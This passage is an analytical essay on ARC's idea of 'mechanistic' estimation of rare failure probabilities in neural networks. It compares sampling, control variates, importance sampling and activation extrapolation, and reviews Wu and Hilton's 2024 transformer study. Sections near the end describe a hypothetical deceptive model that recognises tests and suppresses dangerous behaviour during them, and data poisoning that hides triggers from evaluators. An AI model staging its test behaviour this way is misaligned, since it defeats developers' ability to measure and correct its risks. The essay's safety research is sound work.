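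The advice can include that choice, so the estimator steps through evenly spaced inputs, draws no random numbers and matches the accuracy of sampling. One pair of numbers for each doubling of N is enough for every budget, and for a typical network this is much shorter than the list of weights. ARC's repair, which requires the estimator to work across many contexts, doesn't rule this out, because the same argument applies when the error is averaged over contexts.

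This sequence is as regular as any grid, so a rule that banned it as pseudorandom would need its own definition of "pseudorandom". Without one, replacing "mechanistic" with "no sampling" would make the principle true for typical networks whether or not anyone could explain them.

### Never running the network

A stricter rule would ban running the network at all. In its *Problem Setup*, AIcrowd describes mechanistic estimation as using mathematical properties of the architecture "instead of running forward passes". Cumulant propagation qualifies because, as the Alignment Research Center stresses, it never runs the model. This rule improves on a ban on random sampling because it also excludes grids, programs with fixed seeds and the 66,048-point entry.

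But this rule also excludes exhaustive checking. Running all 1,024 cases of ARC's circuit with ten relevant bits, for instance, leaves nothing to generalise about. People easily confuse exhaustive checking with sampling. For example, *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* calls trying every combination of a four-digit lock a random sampling procedure, "albeit not actually random".

The stricter no-sampling rule also permits some induction. A layer of 256 neurons has about 2.8 million third-order cumulants that involve three different neurons. A program could calculate 1,000 of them and assume that the rest have the same average, without running the network. Winer's criterion forbids this, but the no-sampling rule forbids it only if the program picks the 1,000 at random.

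Both rules go wrong because they classify a program by how it gets its cases, but whether it uses induction depends on whether its estimate relies on an assumption about the cases it leaves out. The no-sampling rule works for the methods ARC was comparing because ordinary Monte Carlo programs rely on their random inputs being typical, and propagation methods draw no random inputs. So a call to a random-number generator is a good reason to check what a program divides by, but the lack of one is weak evidence of deduction, especially in a contest that rewards people for finding good fixed inputs.

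## The view that using structure matters and sampling does not

A commenter on ARC's LessWrong post *Competing with sampling* agreed that knowing a network's structure helps, but thought that avoiding random samples was a side issue. The commenter wanted to shorten one of the post's headings from "Understanding structure helps outperform sampling" to "Understanding structure helps".

The commenter also wanted ARC to call its baseline "simple Monte Carlo", because many other sampling methods have lower variance. According to Hilton, importance sampling still outperforms white-box methods on small language models. This method draws extra inputs from regions where the event of interest is likely, then reweights the results to compensate. ARC's calculations might help choose those regions, and the method would still be sampling.

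The commenter was arguing about where the gains come from and didn't propose a new definition of "mechanistic". But if the gains come from structure, it seems odd to refuse to call a method mechanistic because it also samples.

### Three one-in-a-million conditions

The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s own example of a detector with three independent conditions supports the commenter. The alarm's probability is 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating it takes about 10¹⁸ runs with simple Monte Carlo but only about three million if the conditions are measured separately. Knowing the structure therefore cuts the number of runs by a factor of about 300 billion. ARC adds that understanding the conditions might reduce the number further, but that can save at most the remaining three million runs.

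Three million runs, a million per condition, give only a very rough answer. Each condition occurs once on average and has a 37% chance of never occurring. The chance that all three occur at least once is only about a quarter, so the estimated product is usually zero. With 100 million runs per condition, or 300 million in total, the typical error falls to about 17%. Simple Monte Carlo would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ runs for the same accuracy.

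Sampling 300 million runs can't establish that the conditions are independent. Any two of them should coincide about once in 10¹² runs, so the sample would almost certainly contain no such case. If the third condition held whenever the first two did, the true probability would be 10⁻¹², a million times the estimate. The evidence for independence has to come from the structure of the detector and the network.

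### Control variates

Control variates are a standard way of combining structure with sampling. Suppose the task is to estimate the average of a quantity O, and a cheaper quantity f tends to rise and fall with O. If the mean of f is known exactly, one can average

O − c(f − E[f])

over the sampled runs instead of O, where c is a fixed number. The subtracted part has a mean of zero, so the result is unbiased for any c, as *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) notes in describing how researchers evaluate game-playing agents. The variance of a single run becomes

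Var(O) + c² Var(f) − 2c Cov(O, f),

so a badly chosen c can make matters worse. The best choice is c = Cov(O, f)/Var(f). *Neural Autoregressive Control Variates for the Quantum Monte Carlo Sign Problem* (2026), a physics paper, gives the variance that remains as

Var(O)(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between O and f. With ρ = 0.95, this is 0.0975 of the original variance, so about a tenth of the runs give the same accuracy. With ρ = 0.5, the saving is only a quarter. The physics paper also recommends estimating c from separate data, because reusing the same runs introduces a small bias.

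The small network y = ReLU(|x| − 1) is a good example. Its input x is standard normal, so x² has a mean of exactly 1 and can serve as a control variate. The correlation between y and x² is about 0.976, so using x² this way leaves less than 5% of the variance. Simple Monte Carlo needed about 640 runs to match covariance propagation, but with the control variate about 30 are enough.

The mean of x is also known exactly, but using x as the control variate does not reduce the estimate's variance. The network gives the same output for x and −x, so y and x are uncorrelated. Choosing x² makes sense if you know that the network's output depends only on the size of its input.

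A control variate can itself be a neural network. In *Geometric Integration for Neural Control Variates*, Meister and Harada (2025) train a small MLP to approximate the function they want to average, and apply the method to simulating how light travels through a scene. Because the MLP's activation functions are piecewise linear, Meister and Harada can calculate its average exactly by dividing up the input space. This is a biased estimate of the function's average, so they correct it by sampling the difference between the function and the MLP. The combination can have a lower error than simple Monte Carlo. The exact calculation is deductive by ARC's standard, and the sampling is ordinary induction.

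Other hybrids contain no deduction about a network. *Sim2Val* (2025) covers the case where the exact mean of f is unknown but f is easy to sample, so the mean can be estimated from many samples. With n runs that record both quantities and k more that record only f, the remaining variance is 1 − ρ²k/(n + k) times the original. For ρ = 0.95 and nine runs that record only f for every run that records both, that is about 19% of the original, compared with about 10% when the mean is known.

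This is a problem for the permissive definition of "mechanistic". Someone could try a hundred candidates for f and keep the one that correlates best with O in the sample, without knowing why. If a measured correlation counts as structure, nearly every good statistical method is mechanistic. If it doesn't, the definition has to specify which ways of learning about structure are allowed, and the same question arises as for ARC's definition.

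### Neyman's reply

Eric Neyman, the post's lead author, replied that a mechanistic estimator can beat any sampling method. He agreed with the commenter that sophisticated samplers do better than simple Monte Carlo because they use structure. But he saw no reason why sampling should keep an advantage, since a mechanistic estimator can use the same structure.

Neyman also sketched a proof from the matching sampling principle:

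1. Take any unbiased sampler, Est. It receives a network M_θ and a string of random bits r, and returns an estimate of the network's average output.
2. Treat the random bits as the input of a new function, M′_θ(r) = Est(M_θ, r).
3. Because the sampler is unbiased, the average of M′_θ over r is the average output of M_θ. The variance of M′_θ is the sampler's mean squared error.
4. Apply the principle to M′_θ with ε = 1. It promises a mechanistic estimator that takes about as long as one run of M′_θ and has a squared error no larger than the variance of M′_θ.

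The result is a mechanistic estimator that is at least as accurate as the sampler and takes about the same time. For example, suppose Est runs the small network on 30 random inputs and uses x² as a control variate. One run of M′ then consists of 30 runs of the network and has a variance of about 0.0002, compared with about 0.004 for simple Monte Carlo with 30 runs. The principle requires the mechanistic estimator to match the accuracy of the sampler with the control variate, so the control variate gives the sampler no lasting advantage.

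Neyman said his conclusion only "almost follows". The matching sampling principle provides an estimator for each architecture, and every sampler creates a new architecture. If a sampler changes its method as its budget grows, it creates a new architecture for every budget, and the principle might provide a different estimator and different advice each time. A full proof would need one estimator that works for all these architectures. The same gap appears in the Alignment Research Center's attempt to remove the tolerance ε from the principle by building the number of runs into the architecture. I don't think the gap matters much here, because the argument still produces a mechanistic rival to any one sampler at any one budget.

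The restriction to unbiased samplers matters more. The contest entry that runs every network on the same 66,048 inputs is a biased sampler that ignores r, so its M′ has only one possible output. Running M′ once therefore counts as exhaustive checking, which ARC allows. But using that output to estimate the original network's average still means generalising from 66,048 inputs to all the others, so the estimator is deductive about M′ but not about M.

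The biggest weakness is that nobody has proved the matching sampling principle. ARC's proof for wide random MLPs doesn't cover M′, which is a sampling program wrapped around a network. Anyone who doubts that mechanistic estimators can use all the structure that samplers use will also doubt the principle when Neyman applies it to M′.

Wu and colleagues conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can match or exceed any estimation procedure if it has access to the training history, or to whatever process selected the parameters. They reason that it should never be better to "blindly check things" than to choose deliberately what to check. They call the conjecture bold because it implies that an estimator could predict how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

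They also tested a better sampler, quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling does. It improved on simple Monte Carlo by a factor of about 1 to 10, far less than their own algorithms did. But quasi-Monte Carlo's choice of inputs doesn't depend on the network's weights, so this result is weak evidence about samplers that use a network's structure.

ARC's example of a circuit with only ten relevant input bits allows a more direct comparison. With 512 runs for its 1,024 cases, the errors are:

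| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Simple Monte Carlo | 1/2,048 |
| Random sampling of distinct cases, averaging those checked | 1/4,096 |
| ARC's estimator, counting each unchecked case as 0.5 | 1/8,192 |

If we know which ten bits matter, we can sample without repeats, which halves the error. ARC's estimator halves it again by assuming that the unchecked cases split evenly, and choosing its 512 cases at random does not increase the error.

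That presumption can make the estimate inaccurate. If the circuit outputs 1 in 90% of cases and the advice omits this, ARC's estimator returns about 0.70, while the estimate from a sampler who avoids repeats is typically within 0.01 of the truth. ARC would answer that 90% is too far from 50% to be chance, so the advice was incomplete. That is a fair defence of the principle, but someone with incomplete advice would still get a better estimate from the sampler.

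### Whether randomness itself helps

To support its position, ARC cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Worse Than Random* (2008), which argues that an algorithm never gets its power from noise. If people know that a particular non-random algorithm is so bad that a random one seems better, Yudkowsky's principle is that they should be able to use that knowledge to build a non-random algorithm that is better than the random one. ARC applies this principle to its estimators, concluding that if one is given the advice and still does worse than sampling, the advice didn't fully explain the structure.

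Yudkowsky's main example is a lock with 160,000 possible combinations. Trying 0-0-0-0 over and over is hopeless. Trying random combinations takes 160,000 attempts on average, while going through them in order takes about 80,000.

The commenter agreed that removing randomness is usually a good idea if slightly more complicated code is acceptable, but thought ARC was treating it as the important part. In the lock example, someone who tries combinations in random order without repeating any also needs about 80,000 attempts. The reduction comes from remembering which combinations have failed, and Yudkowsky himself says that any other sequence without repeats is equally good. This reduction is only a factor of two, compared with 300 billion for knowing that the detector has three independent conditions.

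Yudkowsky's principle also can't establish ARC's principle, because he makes an exception for cases where using all of one's knowledge takes more computation than it is worth. In a follow-up, *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008), he quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that a better non-random method generally exists "but requires more thought". ARC's estimators have a fixed time limit, so the dispute is over how much time that thought takes.

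Icard's *Why Be Random?* describes a related view from Bayesian decision theory, that choosing at random is rational only when the options look equally attractive. For an estimator, this means random inputs are acceptable when there is no known reason to favour one input over another. The commenter could accept this too, since importance sampling starts by working out which inputs matter more.

### Judging borderline methods by their uses

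In notes on ARC's research, Alek Westover says "mechanistic" intuitively means something that feels quite different from sampling. If a method seems borderline, he suggests checking whether it is useful for the tasks ARC cares about. He later added a warning that the notes contain major errors, but this suggestion doesn't depend on any of their proofs.

The test separates two hybrids, whereas Winer's rule rejects both and the permissive definition accepts both. One of ARC's main tasks is estimating the probability of failures too rare to appear in a sample. Measuring the three conditions separately works for this task if they really are independent, but an ordinary control variate fails. If no failure occurs in the sample, every recorded value of O is zero, so its measured covariance with f is also zero. The estimated best c is then zero, and the method returns the same estimate of zero as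 simple Monte Carlo.

Westover's test of usefulness comes too late to serve as a definition, though, because ARC uses "mechanistic" to decide which methods are worth developing, and a method's usefulness becomes clear only after someone has developed it. The test's result also depends on the task, since simple Monte Carlo is very useful for estimating ordinary averages. Westover himself finds it unclear why solving ARC's estimation problem would be so valuable, which makes it harder to say what a method should be useful for.

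### Behaviour that a model could stage

The permissive definition has its greatest drawback when the network might be deceptive, because a hybrid still relies on the model's behaviour in tests for the part it estimates by sampling. In *A Mike's-Eye View*, Winer of the Alignment Research Center points out that training has heavily optimised a model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them.

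Suppose a model distinguishes tests from real use and suppresses each of the detector's three conditions during tests. Each condition holds once in a thousand runs in real use but once in a million under test. The developers correctly deduce that the conditions are independent, multiply the measured rates and get 10⁻¹⁸. The true probability in real use is 10⁻⁹, a billion times higher. Using the structure makes the mistake worse, because each measured rate is a thousand times too low and multiplying the rates also multiplies these errors.

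Choosing test inputs at random gives some protection. Yudkowsky makes another exception to his principle for opponents who know one's method, as in rock-paper-scissors against a smarter player. This exception covers a model prepared for a fixed list of test inputs, and drawing fresh inputs defeats that preparation. But fresh inputs don't help against a model that can detect tests in general.

Deduction can also limit the error a staged sample causes. Suppose O is the model's output, f is a simpler function with a known mean, and someone proves from the weights that the two differ by at most 0.01 on every input. The true average of O is then within 0.01 of the mean of f. Adding a sampled correction with c = 1 could improve the estimate if the sample isn't staged, but a staged sample could double the worst-case error to 0.02. Developers who don't trust the model at all would do better to leave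 the correction out.

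## Distributions fitted to sampled activations or sampled data

Covariance propagation calculates a distribution for each layer from the weights. Another method is to run the network on sampled inputs and fit such a distribution to the recorded activations. Wu and Hilton call this activation extrapolation, because the fitted distribution assigns probabilities even to events that did not occur in the sample.

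The two methods can lead to the same curve. In the small network with y = ReLU(|x| − 1), covariance propagation gives the last neuron's input, |x| − 1, a mean of −0.202 and a variance of 0.363. Running the network on 10,000 random inputs would typically give both numbers to within about 0.006, and the calculations from there are identical. Covariance propagation derives the numbers from the weights for the whole input distribution, while the sampled estimates are justified only if the 10,000 inputs were typical.

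### The 2024 experiment

Wu and Hilton compared activation extrapolation with importance sampling on transformers with one, two and four layers, which were very small by 2024 standards. Each model reads a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), gives each of 48,262 possible next tokens a score called a logit, and outputs the token with the highest logit. The task was to estimate how often a model outputs a particular target token when the input is random.

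Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, English words and fragments of Python code, with each position in the input independent of the others. To get reference values, they ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution and counted how often each token appeared as the output. They then chose up to 256 target tokens per distribution, with measured probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and gave each method roughly 65,536 runs. The reference values are imprecise for the rarest tokens, because a one-in-a-billion token should appear about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives its measured probability a typical error of about 50%.

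### Why the normal fit failed

The simplest method records how far the target token's logit falls below the highest logit on each run. It fits a normal distribution to these gaps and calculates the probability that the gap reaches zero. Wu and Hilton replaced the exact tail formula with a similar expression and adjusted its constants to fit the known answers. Even so, the method did barely better than guessing the same probability for every token.

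A normal fit depends on the mean and variance, which mostly reflect ordinary inputs, while the probability of a rare event depends on the shape of the distribution far from the mean. In the small network, the true probability that |x| − 1 exceeds 3 is about 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The normal distribution with the correct mean and variance gives about 5.4 × 10⁻⁸, more than a thousand times too low, although it estimates the average output to within 8%. Calculating the mean and variance from the weights would not help, because the fit already uses the correct values.

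Hilton said in a talk that a normal distribution that fitted the body of the logit data missed the tails. Gabriel Wu, who co-wrote the 2024 study, says in his thesis that he and his co-authors also tried estimators based on covariance propagation. These did poorly because the activations were far from normally distributed, especially when the inputs could take only a few values.

### Splitting activations and recombining them

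Quadratic logit decomposition assumes less about the shape of the distribution. It uses the list of 512 activations from which the model calculates its logits, and works as follows:

1. Record this list on 65,536 runs, then change coordinates so that the recorded numbers are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1.
2. Find the shortest vector in these coordinates that would make the model output the target token, and take its direction.
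3. Split each recorded vector into a part along that direction, a, and a remainder, b.
4. Pair the a from every run with the b from every run, and report the share of pairs that would produce the target.

The 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion pairs. For any given b, the values of a that produce the target form a single interval, so the method can sort the a's and look up how many fall inside that interval without testing each pair.

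Suppose a and b are independent standard normal variables, and the model outputs the target when both exceed 3. The true probability is about 1.8 in a million, so the target will probably never appear in 65,536 runs. But a and b each exceed 3 in about 88 of those runs. Pairing every sampled a with every sampled b gives about 88 × 88 successes out of 4.3 billion pairs, which matches the true probability.

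This is the same shortcut as measuring a detector's conditions separately and multiplying the results, except that nobody has examined the network to check whether the parts are independent. The change of coordinates guarantees only that the parts are uncorrelated in the sample. If a and b never exceeded 3 on the same input, the true probability would be zero, but the estimate would still be about 1.8 in a million.

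How many runs this saves also depends on how evenly the two parts contribute to the target. By Wu and Hilton's formulas for independent normal parts, an event with a probability of one in a billion takes about a billion runs to detect if it depends on a alone, 100,000 if it depends on a + 2b, and 32,000 if it depends on a + b. With two parts, the smallest possible positive estimate is one pair in 4.3 billion, or about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Wu notes that splitting the vector into more parts would multiply the combinations further but would rule out the fast sorting method.

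### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reweights each run to correct for drawing inputs from a distribution that favours the target. If an input x has probability p(x) under the original distribution and q(x) under the new one, a run that produces the target counts as p(x)/q(x), and any other run counts as zero. Suppose a tenth of the inputs drawn from the new distribution produce the target, and each of these is ten million times more likely than under the original. Each success then counts as 10⁻⁷, and the estimate, which is the average over all runs, is 10⁻⁸.

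One of Wu and Hilton's two versions adjusts the token probabilities at each input position separately. It uses gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the target's logit, to find tokens that raise the logit and make them more likely. The other version takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a high target logit. It can therefore find combinations of tokens that matter together, for example when the target appears only if the last two tokens match.

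Both versions have to find inputs that trigger the target, which is sometimes infeasible. ARC's summary of the study, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a particular hash, but treating the output as random still works for estimating that hash's probability.

### The scores

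The study's main measure was the Itakura–Saito loss,

r − ln r − 1,

where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate scores zero. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high only 1.4, so the loss punishes underestimates more. An estimate of zero scores infinity. Since several methods often returned zero, Wu and Hilton first passed every method's estimates through a correction of the form ax^c + b. They chose the constants using the true probabilities of the other tokens.

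Averaged over the eight input distributions, the losses were:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal fit | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess represents simple Monte Carlo, whose estimates are nearly all zero and so become one constant after the correction. Quadratic logit decomposition beat both importance samplers in only one of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution, Spanish text on the one-layer model.

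The methods ranked much the same on a second measure, the squared error of the logarithm, which is easier to interpret. On the four-layer model, the typical error was a factor of about 14 for the constant guess, 9 for the decomposition and 5 for the random walk, so even the best method was not very accurate.

Importance sampling used more computation than the decomposition. The decomposition reuses the same 65,536 runs for all 256 target tokens, whereas importance sampling needs 65,536 new runs for each token, or about 17 million in all, and also has to calculate gradients. When Wu and Hilton gave the decomposition many more runs, it improved but levelled off while still behind the importance samplers. They concluded that the independence assumption was the main limit, because errors from an uneven split should disappear with enough samples. ARC says that the importance samplers were relatively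 simple and that more advanced sampling methods might have beaten them.

Despite the result, ARC remained more interested in activation extrapolation, because training a model to lower its estimates would be a new technique. Training a model to lower an estimate from importance sampling amounts to adversarial training, which depends on finding bad inputs. Activation extrapolation doesn't require a bad input, because it computes its estimate from a fitted distribution.

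### Later work on the same task

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object to the correction used in 2024 because it requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real application. They also report that, for the rarest targets, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns zero. Importance sampling's lead in 2024 therefore depends partly on the correction, which replaced those zeros with better estimates. They propose a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates.

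Their own estimator fits a distribution with heavier tails to the final activations and draws a population of synthetic activations from it. It keeps those that come closest to producing the target, copies them, moves the copies at random and repeats. Each round estimates one fairly large probability, and the final estimate is the product of these probabilities. For example, eight rounds that each keep a tenth of the population would give 10⁻⁸. This method replaces the assumption that a and b are independent, but its accuracy is limited by how well the fitted distribution matches the real activations.

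When overestimates and underestimates were penalized roughly equally, the new estimator beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. Under the Itakura–Saito loss, quadratic logit decomposition could do better, because it tends to overestimate and that loss penalizes overestimates lightly. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of estimator should depend on whether missed failures or false alarms are worse.

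Other work goes beyond single tokens. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) concerns rare output sequences from a fixed input. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many texts with a language model and periodically shift the sampling budget towards the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end in the rare event, judging by the model's internal activations. They report better efficiency and reliability than direct sampling on both small and large modern models. Like Parulekar and Liu's method, this one uses internal information to improve sampling and does not calculate a distribution from the weights.

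### Which of these methods are mechanistic

| Method | Deduces the estimate from structure | Explains causes in the network | Avoids random sampling | Uses structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance propagation | Yes, according to ARC | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Simple Monte Carlo | No | No | No | No |
| Normal fit to logit gaps | Last step only | No | No | Barely |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | Last step only | No | No | Last layer |
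| Importance sampling | No | No | No | Through gradients |
| Parulekar and Liu's estimator | No | No | No | Last layer |
| Liu and colleagues' estimator | No | No | No | Through activations |

The "last step only" entries follow Wu, who calls activation extrapolation a hybrid of sampling and a deduction-projection estimator. The distribution comes from sampling, and the final probability is calculated from it. Under Winer's rule, the estimate as a whole is not mechanistic, because the calculation starts from correlations and averages observed in a sample and assumed to hold in general.

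The permissive view is the only one that accepts any of the newer methods. It gives a surprising result because importance sampling, which Hilton presented as black-box, uses more of the network's interior than quadratic logit decomposition, which Hilton presented as white-box. The gradients in importance sampling depend on the weights in every layer, while the decomposition takes the final activations as given.

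A listener raised part of this problem by asking Hilton why a method that seemed to look only at the model's outputs counted as white-box. Hilton answered that the method splits the activations in the final hidden layer, but that this is roughly equivalent to working with the outputs because a single linear step turns those activations into logits. He said that the methods ARC hopes to develop would do much more with the intermediate layers. He also conceded that the division between white-box and black-box is a little arbitrary, since his black-box methods use gradients, as does ordinary training, which people usually call black-box.

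That answer is fair about the label, but it means that we can learn little from the 2024 result about mechanistic estimation in ARC's sense. Wu makes the same point, arguing that the study modelled only the end of the transformer and so lost any advantage of working layer by layer. The ranking shows that a method based on one independence assumption about the last layer performed worse than two methods that search for inputs.

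Sampling can also play a much smaller part in an estimate. In covariance propagation, a program could approximate the two-dimensional integral for each pair of neurons by drawing random points. Wu accepts that this makes the method slightly less deductive but is "philosophically unbothered", because in two dimensions a program can cover practically the whole space. Winer's rule would forbid it, since the program assumes that the points it drew are typical. The disagreement matters little in practice here because a fine grid with a bound on its error could replace the random points, though no such replacement is available for a distribution over 512 activations.

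Activation extrapolation could still catch some behaviour that tests miss. Hilton imagines a model in which three neurons check different details of a document, and something bad happens only if all three are active at once. Testers might never find a document that activates all three. If each neuron is active on some sampled inputs, recombining the recorded activations could reveal the danger. But if a model keeps one of the neurons inactive throughout testing, that neuron will be zero in every recording and every recombination.

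### Learning the input distribution from data

In all these experiments, the researchers specified the input distribution exactly, but real inputs have no known formula. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View*, Winer points out that no analysis of a model can reveal how often people ask a chatbot for homework help and how often they ask for relationship advice. Finding out requires collecting examples and counting them.

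Winer allows black-box methods for learning about the data, provided the analysis of the model itself stays mechanistic. He thinks this is safe because, although training may have shaped the model's parameters to fool people, nothing optimised the "parameters of nature" to do so.

In Winer's simplest example, each input is a single number x from a normal distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean. The task is to estimate the average of a function f(x) from T observed inputs. A sampler runs f on each observation and averages the results. Winer instead uses the observations only to estimate the mean, then calculates the average of f over the resulting normal distribution. Both methods have a squared error proportional to 1/T, but he says his has the smaller constant.

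The difference in error can be small or very large, depending on f. If the variance is 1, the true mean is 0 and f is ReLU, the sampler's squared error is 0.341/T and that of Winer's method is about 0.25/T. If f instead outputs 1 when x exceeds 4 and 0 otherwise, its true average is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. With 10,000 observations, most likely none will exceed 4 and the sampler will return zero, while Winer's method is typically within about 4% of the true average.

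Most of that gain comes from assuming that the data are normal with a known variance. If the true standard deviation were 1.2 instead of 1, the event would be more than 13 times as likely as Winer's method estimates, and collecting more data would not correct the error. The logits posed the same problem in the 2024 study, but here it arises in the network's inputs. Winer acknowledges that the approach probably needs some prior assumptions about the input distribution, and says that ARC has spent very little time on these problems.

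The exception also changes what "mechanistic" means. Inferring a distribution from observed inputs is the kind of induction that Winer's rule prohibits, but he permits it here because of where the data come from. With this exception, whether an inference is acceptable depends on who or what might have shaped the evidence, as well as on the inference's logical form.

The boundary between data and model is sometimes hard to find. Suppose someone records 10,000 real inputs, calculates their mean μ and covariance Σ, and uses the first layer's weights W to calculate the mean and covariance of that layer's weighted sums, Wμ and WΣWᵀ. The exception allows this. Someone else records the weighted sums themselves on the same inputs and calculates their mean and covariance directly, which looks like activation extrapolation. Both get identical numbers, because the formulas hold for a sample just as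 they do for a distribution, so it would be odd to accept one procedure and reject the other. The procedures differ only from the first ReLU onwards, where a calculation from the mean and covariance needs an assumption about the shape of the distribution, while recordings reflect how the network treated those particular inputs.

### Data that a model or an adversary produced

Winer's reason for trusting data fails when the data come from something that training has optimised. In a long conversation, each new input includes the model's earlier replies, so a model that behaves well only in tests would make the sampled inputs misleading too. By Winer's reasoning, developers could use samples to learn what users write, but would have to derive the model's replies from its weights.

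Wu and Hilton suggest using a separate generative model to define more realistic input distributions. If the developers have that model's weights, they can treat the two models as one larger network whose only input is simple random noise. They then don't need the exception, but the estimator has to analyse both models. If they can see only the generative model's outputs, they are relying on the observed behaviour of a trained system, which Winer's rule was meant to avoid.

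Winer acknowledges one gap in a footnote that exempts "fears of data poisoning", the deliberate planting of misleading examples. In his example of a normal distribution, an attacker who replaced 1% of the observations with the value −10 would lower the estimated mean by 0.1 and reduce the estimated probability that x exceeds 4 by about a third. Values that extreme would be easy to notice. An attacker could do more damage by leaving something out of the data, such as a phrase that triggers bad behaviour and that nobody uses until the attack. Even an honest sample of earlier inputs would not contain it.

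To address gaps like this, Wu and Hilton propose an input distribution wide enough to include the dangerous cases, as Hilton did for the model that waits until 2032. Such a distribution can't just be fitted to past data, because it must include inputs that past data lack. It would also contain a lot of strange text, so they add that developers would need a definition of catastrophe so strict that a harmless model could not meet it by accident.

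## Whether a Gaussian or independence assumption counts as deduction

Covariance propagation replaces each layer's true distribution with a normal one, with no check that the two are close. For a logician, an argument is deductive if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. In the small network y = ReLU(|x| − 1), the premise is that |x| − 1 follows a normal distribution. This premise is false because |x| − 1 never falls below −1, and the resulting estimate of 0.153 is also wrong. Dropping higher cumulants is a similar step, because it sets them to zero whatever their real values are.

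In a footnote to *A Mike's-Eye View*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Winer calls an approximation "heuristic" if it lacks a rigorous justification, such as treating every distribution as Gaussian. He acknowledges that mechanistic estimates typically come from chaining many such assumptions together. The objection is therefore that ARC bans one unchecked assumption, that unseen cases resemble seen ones, but allows many others.

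### Defaults that can be revised

ARC treats these assumptions as defaults, which stand until someone points out a relationship that they ignore. Christiano and colleagues contrast this with a proof checker, which gives no verdict on a statement until it receives a valid proof or disproof. The estimator they want would always give a best guess and revise it as arguments arrive. In their examples, the presumption of independence is the only step that isn't logically valid.

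Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability about 1/(ln N)², which gives about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. This number grows without limit as N increases, so there should be infinitely many pairs.

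The two events are related, and one can calculate how much each relationship changes the estimate. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate by a quarter. Two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 4/9, but x and x + 2 both avoid it only when x leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 3, which has probability 1/3. Divisibility by 5 lowers the estimate by a sixteenth, and divisibility by 7 by a thirty-sixth. Accounting for all the primes raises the original estimate by about 30%.

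Christiano and colleagues distinguish two ways for such an estimate to be wrong. It can be off by chance, as when the uncorrected argument predicts about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100 and there happen to be four. Or someone can notice a relationship that changes the answer completely. For example, the same reasoning predicts with probability 1 that infinitely many pairs x and x + 1 are both prime, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. The probability of 1 accounted for chance but not for undiscovered structure.

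A less obvious failure involves the equation a³ + b³ = c³. If cubes were scattered at random, we would expect infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, about three of them with a and b below a million. A search finds none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. Algebra shows that any solution generates an infinite family of larger ones, and that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimated probability of a solution drops from 1 to 0.

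Adding the covariance and then the third cumulant similarly improved the estimates for the small network, but adding the fourth cumulant made them worse. Christiano and colleagues expect a valid argument to make an estimate worse sometimes. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the default estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has moved the estimate further from the true value.

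The comparison with primes is imperfect because the presumption of independence is meant for cases where nobody knows how two quantities are related. Someone who fits a normal distribution to the output of a ReLU already knows that the true distribution isn't normal, and could calculate its third cumulant. Setting that cumulant to zero saves computation, so it is closer to rounding a number than to guessing an unknown one. It is also easier to check, because someone with more compute can add the next cumulant and see how much the estimate changes, without running the network.

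### Choosing between defaults

Logicians have fixed rules for what counts as a valid step in a proof, but ARC has no equivalent for heuristic arguments. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have, such as estimating a sum by adding the estimates of its terms and ignoring irrelevant arguments, but they know of no estimator that has all six.

Without such rules, different defaults can give different answers to the same question. One of their examples is estimating the total weight of all Hamiltonian cycles in a set of points connected by weighted arrows. A Hamiltonian cycle follows the arrows through every point once and returns to the start, and its weight is the product of the weights of its arrows. One estimate uses the average weight of the arrows leaving each point, and another uses the average weight of the arrows entering each point. Both are reasonable,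 but they can be far apart and even have opposite signs.

Christiano and colleagues combined the two estimates by presuming independence again. The combined estimate worked better on many kinds of random graph, but it was worse than their crudest estimate when a few arrows had very large weights. They found that this happened because their calculation picked arrows at random and could pick the same one twice, which ruled out a valid cycle for both original estimates at once. Correcting for this typically made the combined estimate better than either original.

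If people can choose defaults freely enough, they can justify any conclusion. A standard model in number theory treats the primes as a random set that includes each number x with probability 1/ln x. Christiano and colleagues point out that someone who could add any proven fact about the primes, and treat them as otherwise random, could reach any answer they liked.

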